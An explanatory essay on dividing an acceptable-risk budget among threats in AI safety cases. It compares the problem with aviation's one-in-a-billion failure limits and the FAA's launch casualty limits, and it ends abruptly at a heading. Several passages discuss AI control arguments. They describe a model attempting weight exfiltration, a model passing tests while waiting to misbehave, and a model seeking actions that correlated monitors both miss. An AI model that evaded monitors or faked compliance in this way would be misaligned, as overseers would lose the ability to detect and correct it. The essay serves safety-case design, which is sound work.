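# Dividing an acceptable-risk budget among threats in AI safety cases

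## What a risk budget means in an AI safety case

An AI safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety cases were in use before they were applied to AI, and six industries in the United Kingdom rely on them. A developer writes the case, and an evaluator, who may be a regulator or an industry committee, decides whether to accept it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the method could work for advanced AI. Under its definition, the developer must show that the estimated probability of the system causing a catastrophe stays below an acceptable threshold during the deployment window. This window is the period for which the system may operate before evaluators reassess it.

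A risk budget is the total probability of catastrophe, or total expected harm, that someone judges tolerable for one deployment over a stated period. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, summed over all outcomes. Because a catastrophe could happen in several ways, someone also has to decide how much of the budget to allot to each.

### Threats and the arguments that cover them

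A claim as broad as "this system will not cause a catastrophe" is hard to test, so developers break it into threat models. A threat model, or threat, is one way an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe. For instance, terrorists might use a chatbot to develop a biological weapon, or an AI agent might copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) off the company's servers. Developers need a separate argument for each threat, and Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four kinds.

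An inability argument is a claim that the system could not cause the harm even with every restriction removed. For biological weapons, a red team playing the attacker would work out how a terrorist might use the system. The team would then write safer "proxy tasks", such as questions about weapon development, that a system would have to master before it could help with the real plan. The developer would train the model specifically to do these tasks. If the model still failed, and if the training would have brought out any hidden skill, the developer could conclude that the model cannot help with the real plan either.

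In a control argument, the developer grants that the system might be dangerous on its own and relies on the restrictions around it to prevent harm. To address the threat that the system copies the weights out, the developer would assume it is trying as hard as it can to do so, have a red team look for the best methods, and measure how often monitoring catches the attempts.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system would not do the harm even if it could. For loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, the developer would present tests showing that the system followed its rules in a wide variety of situations. The weakness is that a system waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave might pass the same tests.

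In a deference argument, human evaluators accept the conclusions of AI advisors whose judgment is at least as reliable as their own. This kind of argument might suit a threat such as a coordinated shutdown by thousands of AI systems in hospitals and power grids, where the interactions are too complicated for people to check.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability arguments toward deference arguments as systems became more capable. The first step, away from inability, is already visible in cyber risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model from before 2026 completed the attack, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed it in six of ten trials. An inability argument that held for one model can fail for its successor, and a single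 safety case may have to argue inability for one threat and control for another.

### The budget condition

Suppose that a safety case covers *n* threats. The argument about each threat establishes a per-threat bound, an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe by that route. Call the bounds p₁ to pₙ, the risk budget B, and an allowance for threats that nobody has listed u. The deployment is within budget if, over the stated window,

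p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u ≤ B

The separate bounds and the allowance must add up to no more than the total. By the union bound, the chance that at least one threat occurs is at most this sum, whether or not the threats are independent.

A developer can plan to keep total risk within the budget by assigning each threat a share and requiring an argument that the threat's risk is no higher than that share. An allocation rule is a procedure for choosing the shares. For example, a developer might divide a yearly budget of 0.1% into 0.02% for biological weapons, 0.03% for cyberattacks, 0.03% for loss of control and 0.02% for everything unlisted (these figures are invented). If evaluators compared each of the three listed threats with the full 0.1%, all three could pass even if their risks added up to 0.3%.

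The allowance u addresses a long-standing complaint about safety cases. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. They propose adding a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, for evaluators to weigh against the safety case. This should reduce the risk from unlisted threats, but it does not measure what remains, so the size of u is a matter of judgment.

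A bound on risk is also only as reliable as the argument for it. Confidence is the probability that the argument's claim is true, which is different from the probability of catastrophe stated in the claim. Suppose an evaluator has 95% confidence in an argument that some risk is at most 0.02%, and thinks the risk could be as high as 1% if the argument is wrong. The overall risk could then reach 0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 1%, or 0.069%, more than three times the bound. Arguments about different threats can also share an assumption, and if it is false, all of them are weakened. For example, two inability arguments might both assume that training brings out a model's hidden skills.

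### What must match before anyone can add

The condition makes sense only if every bound refers to the same period. A bound of 0.01% a month amounts to about 0.12% over a year, which is higher than a bound of 0.05% a year. Adding the two figures without converting them gives 0.06%, when the yearly total is about 0.17%. The time allowed for harm to appear also matters. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that a twelve-month limit would suit the business calendar, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A model could therefore contribute to an attack that happens after the limit has passed.

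The definition of catastrophe also has to match. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A bound on events that kill more than 50 people also covers events that kill thousands, but a bound on only the larger events would leave part of the risk uncounted in a budget that uses the lower threshold.

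Risk estimates can measure different things even when they are all in dollars. An expected harm of $1 billion a year could mean a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each, or a 1% chance of one that costs $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch when they compare their estimate of total annual harm across many kinds of attack with the $1 billion figure in SB-53, which applies to a single incident.

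Finally, a bound can be absolute or marginal. An absolute bound limits the total probability or harm of an outcome, whatever its cause, while a marginal bound limits how much a deployment adds to the risk that would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues think marginal limits usually suit dangers that predate AI, such as cyberattacks. But they note that the baseline is often unclear, because it could be a world without current AI systems or one that already contains competitors' models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that if developers keep measuring against a shifting baseline, absolute risk may rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

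### Where the total might come from

The condition does not set the value of B. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1%, but only as an example of a possible acceptable threshold. They recommend that regulators set lower thresholds for worse outcomes, with a much lower threshold for the total disempowerment of humanity than for an event that kills between 10 and 100 people. On this view, a safety case may need several budgets, one for each level of severity.

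It is unclear whether developers should commit to such numbers. Koessler and colleagues, who call a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a "risk threshold", see advantages in doing so. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterward that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It can also hold different dangers to the same standard, whereas thresholds based on model capabilities may inadvertently tolerate much more risk in one area than in another.

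Koessler and colleagues' main objection is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, the worst events are improbable, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. A firm limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and choosing the limit means taking a position on contested moral questions, such as how much weight to give future generations. They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions and help to set capability thresholds, but should not determine either. A risk budget used as a strict pass-or-fail rule would go further than they recommend. Their objection is serious, but a company that deploys a system still accepts some level of risk, whether or not it names a figure.

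Practice in other industries offers only partial guidance. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have set limits by looking at the risks people accept in everyday activities like driving, by weighing costs against benefits, or, most often, by copying limits from elsewhere. The copying may explain why many regulators use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. But the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

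Most proposals since then have focused more on the form of a limit than on its size. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, ideally expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. As an illustration, they give a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should choose the actual level through a democratic process, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept in each domain. The $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use is a reference point from existing law, and they describe the values in their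 cyber model as illustrative.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has gone further and recommended a number. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), a press article, quotes him as arguing that if a one-in-ten-million chance of nuclear meltdown per year is acceptable, an acceptable chance of human extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. These limits are 100,000 to a million times lower than 0.1%, though they apply to a much worse event.

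The analogy with nuclear power can support other answers. Russell sets the acceptable risk of extinction only 10 to 100 times lower than that of a meltdown. This factor is small given how many more people would die, so one could argue for a still lower figure. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI could argue for a higher one. Russell gives a time period for the meltdown risk but none for the extinction risk, so his figure could not serve as B until someone supplied a deployment window. He also urged governments, in remarks to NDTV, to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, which again suggests several budgets.

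There is no official figure for acceptable AI risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, observed that international efforts had yet to agree on risk tolerances for AI, and stressed the need for democratic deliberation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, still describes thresholds for intolerable risk as an emerging area.

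### Separate judgments without a total

Even without an agreed total, a developer could explain how its judgments about separate threats combine. Ziosi and colleagues found in their April 2026 literature review that this step is underdeveloped. Developers' safety frameworks tend to judge whether each risk is acceptable separately, and often omit or leave implicit how to combine the risks and what criteria the overall risk must meet. One reason is that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards, and these don't provide probabilities to add.

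Risks are also hard to combine because the losses from a cyberattack, the deaths from a biological weapon, the erosion of public trust and the violation of people's rights have no obvious common scale, and developers can quantify some of them far better than others. Risks also interact, and combining them discards information. Established risk management has ways to aggregate risks, from weighted sums to methods that model how risks depend on one another. It also has a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which permits a risk in one place if risk has been reduced by at least as much elsewhere. But Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such methods apply to frontier AI.

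Comparing different kinds of harm is probably less of a problem for a budget that covers only catastrophes. If B is the probability that damage or deaths will exceed a stated threshold, nobody has to convert lost trust into dollars. However, an event just past the threshold then counts the same as one a thousand times worse.

Ziosi and colleagues also leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. Under the budget condition, a threat whose bound exceeds B rules out the deployment. A threat whose bound exceeds its share but not B is a harder case, because another threat's bound may be below its share. Someone has to decide beforehand whether developers may move risk between shares.

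The condition leaves several questions open, and aviation regulators, engineers and AI researchers have all dealt with some part of this problem. Should threats receive equal shares, or should the shares depend on how hard each risk is to reduce? When does one total work better than a set of separate limits? What can an evaluator add up when one argument yields a probability, another a degree of confidence and another only a marginal bound? How should an evaluator count a threat for which experts cannot agree on any probability? If several arguments depend on the assumption that tests predict how a system will behave in use, how far do the bounds rise together when that assumption fails? What prevents a developer from meeting every per-threat limit by splitting one large threat into several smaller ones?

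## Civil aviation: one total shared among a hundred assumed failures

Aviation regulators have been dividing a risk budget since the 1960s. Their best-known result is a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of each catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition is a state of the airplane caused by one or more failures or errors, such as a loss of pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

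The limit applies to large airplanes in the United States and Europe, through the guidance on section 25.1309 of their airworthiness standards. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains where the limit came from in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can comply. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also explains this in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which covers the European rule on system safety as well.

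### From an accident record to one in a billion

The British Civil Aviation Authority developed the approach for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It began with a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours, which EASA describes as historical evidence. Airplane systems, such as hydraulics and flight controls, accounted for roughly 10% of these accidents. The authority reasoned that systems in a new design should do no worse, and this gave it a total. It then assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

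10⁻⁶ × 10% = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour (1 in 10 million) for all systems together

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (1 in a billion) for each failure condition

In the budget condition, B is 10⁻⁷ and each share is B/100. This value of B is based on the judgment that new airplanes should be at least as safe as old ones. EASA's only argument for that judgment in its guidance is that it seems reasonable.

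The authority originally limited only the sum of the probabilities of all catastrophic failure conditions, which the Concorde standard capped at 10⁻⁷. During certification, however, it found that analyzing every hazard to confirm the sum was, in the FAA's words, "onerous and somewhat impractical". Nobody can tell whether an airplane meets the total until engineers have analyzed all of its systems, so a team designing the landing gear would have to wait for figures from every other team. With a fixed share, each team knows its target from the start. The British later applied the same approach to other aircraft, and the FAA adopted it in 1982.

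Less severe failure conditions have looser limits: 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" conditions and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. A failure that might kill one passenger can count as hazardous, so its limit can be 100 times looser than the limit for catastrophic conditions. When the FAA revised its rules, Transport Canada argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA kept the distinction in its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), citing long-standing practice and consistency with EASA.

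### What if there are not a hundred?

EASA's guidance states that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily", and an earlier European text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, uses the same word. Neither the FAA nor EASA traces the figure to a count of failure conditions in a real airplane. The FAA says the British authority assumed "no more than" 100 conditions, which would make the figure a ceiling, while EASA says "about" 100, which makes it an estimate that could be too high or too low.

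The total rises or falls in proportion to the real number:

| Catastrophic failure conditions | Total if each is at 10⁻⁹ | Share that would keep the total at 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth of the budget | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷, the whole budget | 10⁻⁹ |
| 500 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the budget | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If an aircraft had only 20 failure conditions, manufacturers would face a limit five times stricter than the total requires. The 80 unused shares would serve as an allowance for unlisted conditions, like the u in the budget condition. If it had 500, systems alone could cause serious accidents at half the historical rate for all causes.

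These totals assume that every condition is exactly at its limit. Many are probably well below it, but some may be above it. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA can accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. A hundred conditions at that level would add up to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Small shares of the risk can also look safer individually than they are together. The FAA calls a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the operational life of all airplanes of a type. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in that fleet, so it fits the description. A hundred such conditions would cause about six accidents on average.

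Aviation's limit is a rate per flight hour rather than a budget for a fixed period, so the number of accidents it permits doubles when traffic doubles. An AI limit per task or per conversation would also permit more failures as use grew, whereas a limit for a whole deployment window would become harder to meet.

### Does anyone check the sum?

US and European rules limit the probability of each catastrophic failure condition but set no numerical limit on the total. Near the end of the FAA's recommended process, the manufacturer reviews the safety assessments of all the systems together to verify that the whole airplane meets the requirements. This review matters because failures that are minor separately can be catastrophic in combination. But the requirements it checks are limits on individual conditions, so an airplane can pass without anyone adding up the probabilities and comparing the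 total with 10⁻⁷.

The FAA states that its numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and that it has kept them because the safety of airplanes in service remains acceptable. In effect, it checks the total against experience. If the assumed count had been far too low, there should have been more accidents caused by systems. The accident record is evidence for the FAA's whole approach, including its design rules and engineering judgment, so it can't be used to determine how much the 10⁻⁹ limit contributed.

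Equal division also ignores how hard each risk is to reduce. A manufacturer that gets one condition down to 10⁻¹² cannot let another rise to 10⁻⁸ in exchange. Giving larger shares to the conditions that are most expensive to reduce might achieve the same total for less money, but someone would have to estimate those costs before setting any share.

### From a failure condition to its parts

Engineers connect each limit to individual parts with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure condition and works down to the failures that could cause it. Failures that must all happen meet at an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. When any one of several events is enough, they meet at an OR gate and their probabilities add, which is the union bound again and is very nearly exact when the probabilities are small.

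Suppose, as a simplified example, that an airplane loses pitch control if both of its hydraulic supplies fail or both of its flight computers fail. For a one-hour flight, the designers might split the limit of 10⁻⁹ at the OR gate, giving 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to each pair. Both supplies have to fail, so each may fail with a probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or once in 45,000 hours. That rate is far easier to check than one in a billion hours. One airplane would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, but operators can soon learn from a fleet whether a part fails every 45,000 hours.

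Designers can also shift risk between the parts that contribute to a single failure condition. The FAA gives the example of a catastrophe that needs two failures, one of which may go unnoticed for many flights. If the hidden failure is present 1 time in 1,000, the other part may fail at a rate of up to 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the other part fails ten times as often, the hidden failure may be present only 1 time in 10,000. Both combinations give a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

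A longer example in the circular has seven combinations of failures that could each cause the same catastrophic condition during a 2.5-hour flight. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the limit. So engineers add probabilities within a failure condition, even though they are not required to add them across conditions.

The design in this example still fails because the rule also limits hidden failures. One hidden failure has a 0.4% chance of being present, above the maximum of 0.1%. Once another is present, further failures that could cause the catastrophe occur at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about three times what the rule allows. The average risk can be 10⁻⁹ per hour even if the airplane is one failure away from a crash on a small number of flights.

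EASA adopted such limits in 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024. The FAA explained that system failures had led to accidents and other incidents, and that some of these happened partly because design standards did too little to control hidden failures. Its earlier regulations had allowed it to certify an airplane with a hidden failure that could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe.

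### Independence and the single-failure rule

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the failures are independent. If 1% of failures in the hydraulic example have a cause that disables both supplies at once, the chance of losing both is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than 400 times the share for that pair.

The FAA therefore describes three kinds of analysis for testing independence. In a zonal analysis, engineers look for equipment installed so close together that the failure of one item could damage the others. In a particular risk analysis, they consider events outside the systems, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tire. A common mode analysis covers mistakes in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect several parts in the same way.

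Manufacturers have a strong reason to do this work well. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. Engineers have to assume that any one part could fail on any flight. A part with an estimated failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would meet the numerical limit, but it could not be the only thing preventing a crash. The rule has a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for it.

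Airbus and Bombardier asked the FAA to exclude from a related rule, on how system failures affect an airplane's structure, any single failure that the manufacturer could show was extremely improbable. Boeing supported including single failures regardless of probability. The FAA included them, concluding that an exclusion would reduce safety.

The single-failure rule protects against errors in failure-rate estimates. If an airplane depends on one part and its estimated failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ is badly wrong, nothing else prevents a crash when that part fails. An independent backup that fails once in 45,000 hours would still work on nearly every flight, even if the estimate for the main part was far off.

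The rule also matters because the calculation does not cover every source of failure. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight-crew errors, and for complex software it relies on a rigorous development process instead of a failure rate. It also warns that meeting the 10⁻⁹ figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

### Which of aviation's advantages an AI developer has

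Aviation started with an observed accident rate, a fairly stable list of possible failures, and parts that engineers could test. An AI developer has no comparable accident rate, and its list of threats is incomplete. It can test some parts of its system, mostly in the safeguards around the model.

Koessler and colleagues noted how little data there is on AI incidents, and a short period without a catastrophe adds little. Five years without one would rule out only rates above about 0.6 catastrophes a year, with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 0.1% a year with the same confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. A developer could count conversations instead of years, since a popular chatbot has billions of them. But this would help mainly with harms that could quickly follow an ordinary conversation, and less with a biological weapon that takes years to build or a model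 that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises.

Concorde had no service record of its own either, so the British authority relied on experience with earlier airplanes. Relying on earlier systems is harder to justify for AI when abilities change quickly from one model to the next. Mythos Preview, for example, completed the simulated network attack that no pre-2026 model had finished. Aviation could also correct a bad assumption about the number of failure conditions by learning from accidents, whereas the first such accident with AI might be the catastrophe the budget is meant to prevent.

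Airplane designers can list possible failures by going through each function of the airplane and asking what would happen if it were lost or went wrong. A general-purpose AI system has no fixed set of functions, and its users keep finding new ones. Some of the most serious threats also involve a terrorist, or the AI system itself, trying to cause harm. Aviation's calculations do not cover these threats, because both agencies exclude sabotage from the outside events they ask manufacturers to consider.

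Checking the total risk is easier for an AI developer than it was for the British authority, which gave up on checking the sum because there were too many failure conditions to analyze together. An AI safety case might cover only five or ten threats. Adding their bounds is simple, and the hard part is getting a credible bound for each. The developer may therefore not need aviation's equal shares and assumed count, which were a workaround for the large number of failure conditions.

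AI comes closest to matching aviation in having testable parts, at least for control arguments. A red team can measure how often a monitor misses a harmful action, even though nobody can break a neural network into components with known failure rates. A developer could then draw a fault tree in which a catastrophe requires the model to attempt something harmful and two monitors to miss it. If each monitor misses 1% of attempts and the misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000. But if the monitors tend to miss the same actions, both could miss as many as 1 in 100, and a model trying to avoid detection would look for those actions. Under the FAA's convention, the two monitors would count as one safeguard until the developer showed that they fail independently. A developer could adopt that convention without an accident record.

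## Rocket launches: separate hazard limits replaced by one total

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, for which it adds up the risks from different hazards and compares the sum with a limit. It doesn't require this for airplanes. Before 2016, the operator of an expendable rocket (one that flies only once) had to meet a separate limit for each of three hazards to the public: falling debris, toxic release (such as a cloud of propellant vapor), and "far field blast overpressure" (a pressure wave that can shatter windows far from an explosion). The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with one.

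### Expected casualties as a unit

The FAA measures the risk to the public as a whole in expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously hurt. If a rocket has a 2% chance of failing, and a failure would cause 0.0015 casualties on average because most debris lands in the sea, the launch has 0.00003 expected casualties, or 30 per million launches.

A casualty is anyone who suffers an injury of level 3 ("serious") or higher on a six-level medical scale, where level 6 is unsurvivable, so a death counts the same as a serious injury. Expected casualties are easier to add than probabilities because their sum is exact, not just an upper limit, once analysts correct for anyone counted twice.

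The table gives the main limits in casualties per million launches or re-entries. The last column comes from *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online federal code, as it stood in August 2026. The code includes Part 450, the licensing rules that the FAA issued in 2020.

| Who is at risk | Before the 2016 rule | 2016 rule | Part 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, from a launch | 30 for each of three hazards | 100 for all three together | 100 for all three together |
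| The public, from a re-entry | 30 for debris from launch and re-entry together | 100 for debris and toxic release | 100 for all three hazards |
| Any one person, from an expendable rocket's launch | 1 for each hazard | 1 for each hazard | 1 for all three together |

### The same launch under both rules

The first two launches below are examples from the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2014), the proposal that led to the rule. The third is invented.

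| Debris | Toxic release | Blast | Total | Three limits of 30 | One limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | passes | passes |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 31 | fails | passes |
| 70 | 5 | 5 | 80 | fails | passes |

Under the old limits, the FAA would have allowed the first launch and refused the second, which is about a third as dangerous. The agency concluded that it should judge launches by how many people they could seriously injure, regardless of the hazard.

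The same problem arose in practice in 2013, when SpaceX asked to launch a research satellite on a rocket whose blast risk was likely to exceed the limit of 30. The FAA's *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013) describes the debris and toxic risks as very low. Preliminary calculations put the total risk below 100 about 40% of the time that September. The FAA granted the waiver, using the total as its test.

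When the rule changed, any launch that met the three separate limits of 30 also met the new combined limit, because its total could be at most 90. Under a proposal from 2000, the FAA would have set a single limit of 30 for all three hazards together, so a launch could have met each separate limit and still failed the combined one. For example, a launch with 20 for debris, 15 for toxic release and 10 for blast would have failed with a total of 45.

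If the list of hazards were longer, with six hazards that each had a limit of 30, a launch with a risk of 28 from each would pass all six tests with a total risk of 168.

### Why the FAA changed its mind

The FAA had called a single total "ideal" years before it adopted one. When it proposed a combined limit of 30 in 2000, companies objected that the figure was too low. The agency considered a higher total but decided that it lacked the historical data to justify one. It instead set three separate limits of 30, the figure the U.S. Air Force was using. Together these allowed a total of 90, even though the FAA had been unwilling to defend a total above 30.

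The FAA also doubted that the three risks could be added, because the hazards injured people in different ways and analysts made different cautious assumptions for each. For blast, they might assume that everyone was indoors, near glass that could shatter, and for toxic release that some people were outdoors. By 2014, the FAA thought it could deal with both problems. Every estimate counted injuries of level 3 or higher, and analysts could use realistic assumptions about where people would be. Even if they kept the cautious ones, most of the total would come from one hazard and one set of assumptions, because conditions that increase one hazard usually reduce another.

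This reasoning is useful for AI safety cases, where one argument may bound risk by assuming the worst about users and another by assuming the worst about the model. If the bounds are valid, their sum is a valid bound on the total risk, but it may be much higher than the real risk.

The FAA took its new figure from the Air Force and NASA, which both adopted a combined limit of 100 in 2010. By then the Air Force had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the old limit of 30. The FAA had also needed to waive its own limits for every commercial mission to the International Space Station, and by law it may regulate only as far as safety requires.

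A record of launches without casualties is weak evidence for the new limit. Over 5,000 launches, a risk of 30 casualties per million launches would produce an average of 0.15 casualties, and a risk of 100 per million would produce 0.5, so the most likely outcome in either case is no casualties. ACTA, a company that analyzes launch risk, raised a similar objection about the missions flown under waivers, calling their success statistically irrelevant. The FAA replied that it was relying on the Air Force's and NASA's review of the data. That may be reasonable, but the case for 100 per million then depends on those agencies' reasons. One published rationale comes from IAASS, an international space safety association, which recommended the same limit partly to keep the yearly risk to people on the ground at a third of the risk from conventional aviation.

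### Comments and rounding

Nine companies and individuals commented on the proposal. None opposed adding the three hazards together, and they disagreed mainly about how high the total limit should be. Blue Origin wanted 1,000 per million, because the government had sometimes accepted that much risk for its own re-entries. The FAA refused, arguing that a routine limit should be stricter than what might be acceptable in unusual circumstances.

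The sharpest dispute was over rounding. The FAA rounds the total to one significant digit before comparing it with the limit of 100, so a launch at 149 passes and one at 151 fails. ACTA pointed out that this raised the limit by about 50% in practice, and called the difference between 100 and 149 "real and significant". The FAA answered that its estimates were too uncertain for that difference to be meaningful. The Delta II rocket had failed in 9 of 227 launches, yet valid estimates of its chance of failing on the next flight still ranged from under 2% to over 4%.

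Uncertainty is a good reason for not treating 149 as precise, but not for making the rule more lenient. If the true risk could be twice the estimate, a regulator could just as well lower the limit to leave a margin. ACTA suggested a limit of 90, which rounding would have turned into an effective limit of 95. The FAA rejected this as too precise, although 9 × 10⁻⁵ also has only one significant digit. AI risk estimates are likely to be much less certain, so anyone who sets a budget should decide in advance how to treat a total that is slightly over it.

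### One budget or two for launch and re-entry

Some missions launch a capsule and later bring it back. The FAA originally applied one debris limit of 30 to both stages combined, because separate limits would have allowed a total of 60. SpaceX's first capsule mission, in 2010, exceeded the combined limit with a total of 47, though launch and re-entry would each have met a separate limit of 30. The FAA granted a waiver because SpaceX would check the capsule's condition in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down.

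The 2016 rule made this separation permanent, with a limit of 100 each for launch and re-entry. The FAA reasoned that different companies may run the two phases, and that the phases endanger different populations. It also argued that under a shared limit, a launch could use up the whole budget and leave nothing for re-entry. The re-entry estimate would also depend on the launch, so a rocket that often fails on the way up would have a lower re-entry risk because fewer capsules would come back.

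Suborbital flights kept a single limit. The company Sierra Nevada wanted two, but XCOR, which was developing suborbital vehicles, argued that these flights come down within minutes, with no decision to make in between, and the FAA agreed. The distinction between suborbital and orbital flights didn't fit SpaceX's Starship well, because its test flights nearly reached orbit. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) treats them as suborbital, so one limit of 100 would have covered the whole flight. Instead, the FAA allowed 200 in total, with no more than 100 for the part after the upper stage's engines first shut down.

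A similar test could help with AI. There is a case for budgeting a model's release to a small group separately from its wide release, but only if the developer will use new evidence to decide whether to go ahead with the second. Even then, the public faces the sum of both risks, and separate budgets can leave gaps. For rockets, ACTA noted that neither limit covered a capsule that failed its check in orbit and eventually fell to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA agreed, and explained that the law let it license only deliberate re-entries.

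### Limits for one person and for one accident

The collective limit does not control who bears the risk, so a single person living next to a launch site could face the entire 1-in-10,000 chance of becoming a casualty. The FAA therefore also limits each person's risk to one in a million per launch, which is 100 times stricter.

An individual limit alone would not be enough either. If a launch exposed a million people to a risk of 1 in 100 million each, everyone's risk would be far below the individual limit, but the expected casualties would be 0.01, or 100 times the collective limit.

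The FAA kept the individual limit in 2016 partly because operators could meet it. Operators can nearly always find a reasonable way to protect a particular person, so the FAA had never waived this limit and had refused the one waiver request it considered. Orbital Sciences asked for a looser limit based on past launches. The FAA replied that the United States had conducted no more than a few thousand launches, too few for a one-in-a-million risk to show up.

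Part 450 later combined the three hazards in the individual limit as well. Previously, a person near an expendable rocket could face a one-in-a-million risk from each hazard, or three in a million in total. The change made the individual limit stricter, although combining the hazards had made the collective limit looser. Whether a combined limit is stricter or looser than separate ones depends on the total the regulator chooses.

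Part 450 also addresses accidents that could hurt many people at once, which expected casualties alone do not distinguish from more frequent small ones. Operators can guard against such accidents by showing that any foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. As with aviation's single-failure rule, a low probability of failure doesn't help meet this limit. Operators can instead rely on a system that aborts the flight, or on demonstrated reliability. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes proposals that would change how operators provide this protection but leave the collective limit unchanged.

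An AI risk budget could add the same kinds of limits. A cap on total expected harm would not stop a developer from concentrating the risk on one city or accepting a small chance of an enormous disaster.

### What a single total lets an operator trade

The FAA stopped assigning shares of the budget and kept only the total, B. An operator that cannot reduce its debris risk can now compensate by using a less toxic propellant. The change avoids forcing companies to spend money on reducing a hazard that is already small, and the FAA expected it to remove the need for 38 waivers over ten years.

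The benefit of trading risk between hazards depends on how accurate the risk estimates are. If analysts underestimate toxic risk by a factor of ten, the true toxic risk could reach 300 under a separate limit of 30, but 1,000 under a single limit of 100 if the operator uses the whole total on toxic release. This matters more for AI, where a developer might have good measurements for one threat and only expert judgment for another. Under a single total, the developer has an incentive to shift risk toward the threat with the most optimistic estimate. One remedy is to keep the total and add a looser cap on each threat, which allows some trading but prevents any one threat from using the entire budget.

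Separate limits prevent the trade. But as with aviation's assumed hundred failure conditions, they fix the total permitted risk only if the list of hazards is fixed. Adding a hazard with its own limit of 30 raises the total by 30, and so does splitting an existing hazard into two with a limit of 30 each. With a single total, a new hazard has to fit into the existing budget.

The 2016 limit excluded people on ships. Part 450 includes them but keeps the limit at 100. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026) objects that some launches that met the old rules may no longer be allowed. The committee, made up of industry and government representatives, wants the FAA to raise the limits or return to its earlier way of protecting ships. But if the risk to ships was always there, the old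 total was incomplete, and raising the limit would accept that risk without reducing it.

The FAA's total covers only three named hazards. It includes no allowance like the u in the budget condition, and the agency judges any other hazard case by case.

### More launches, more risk

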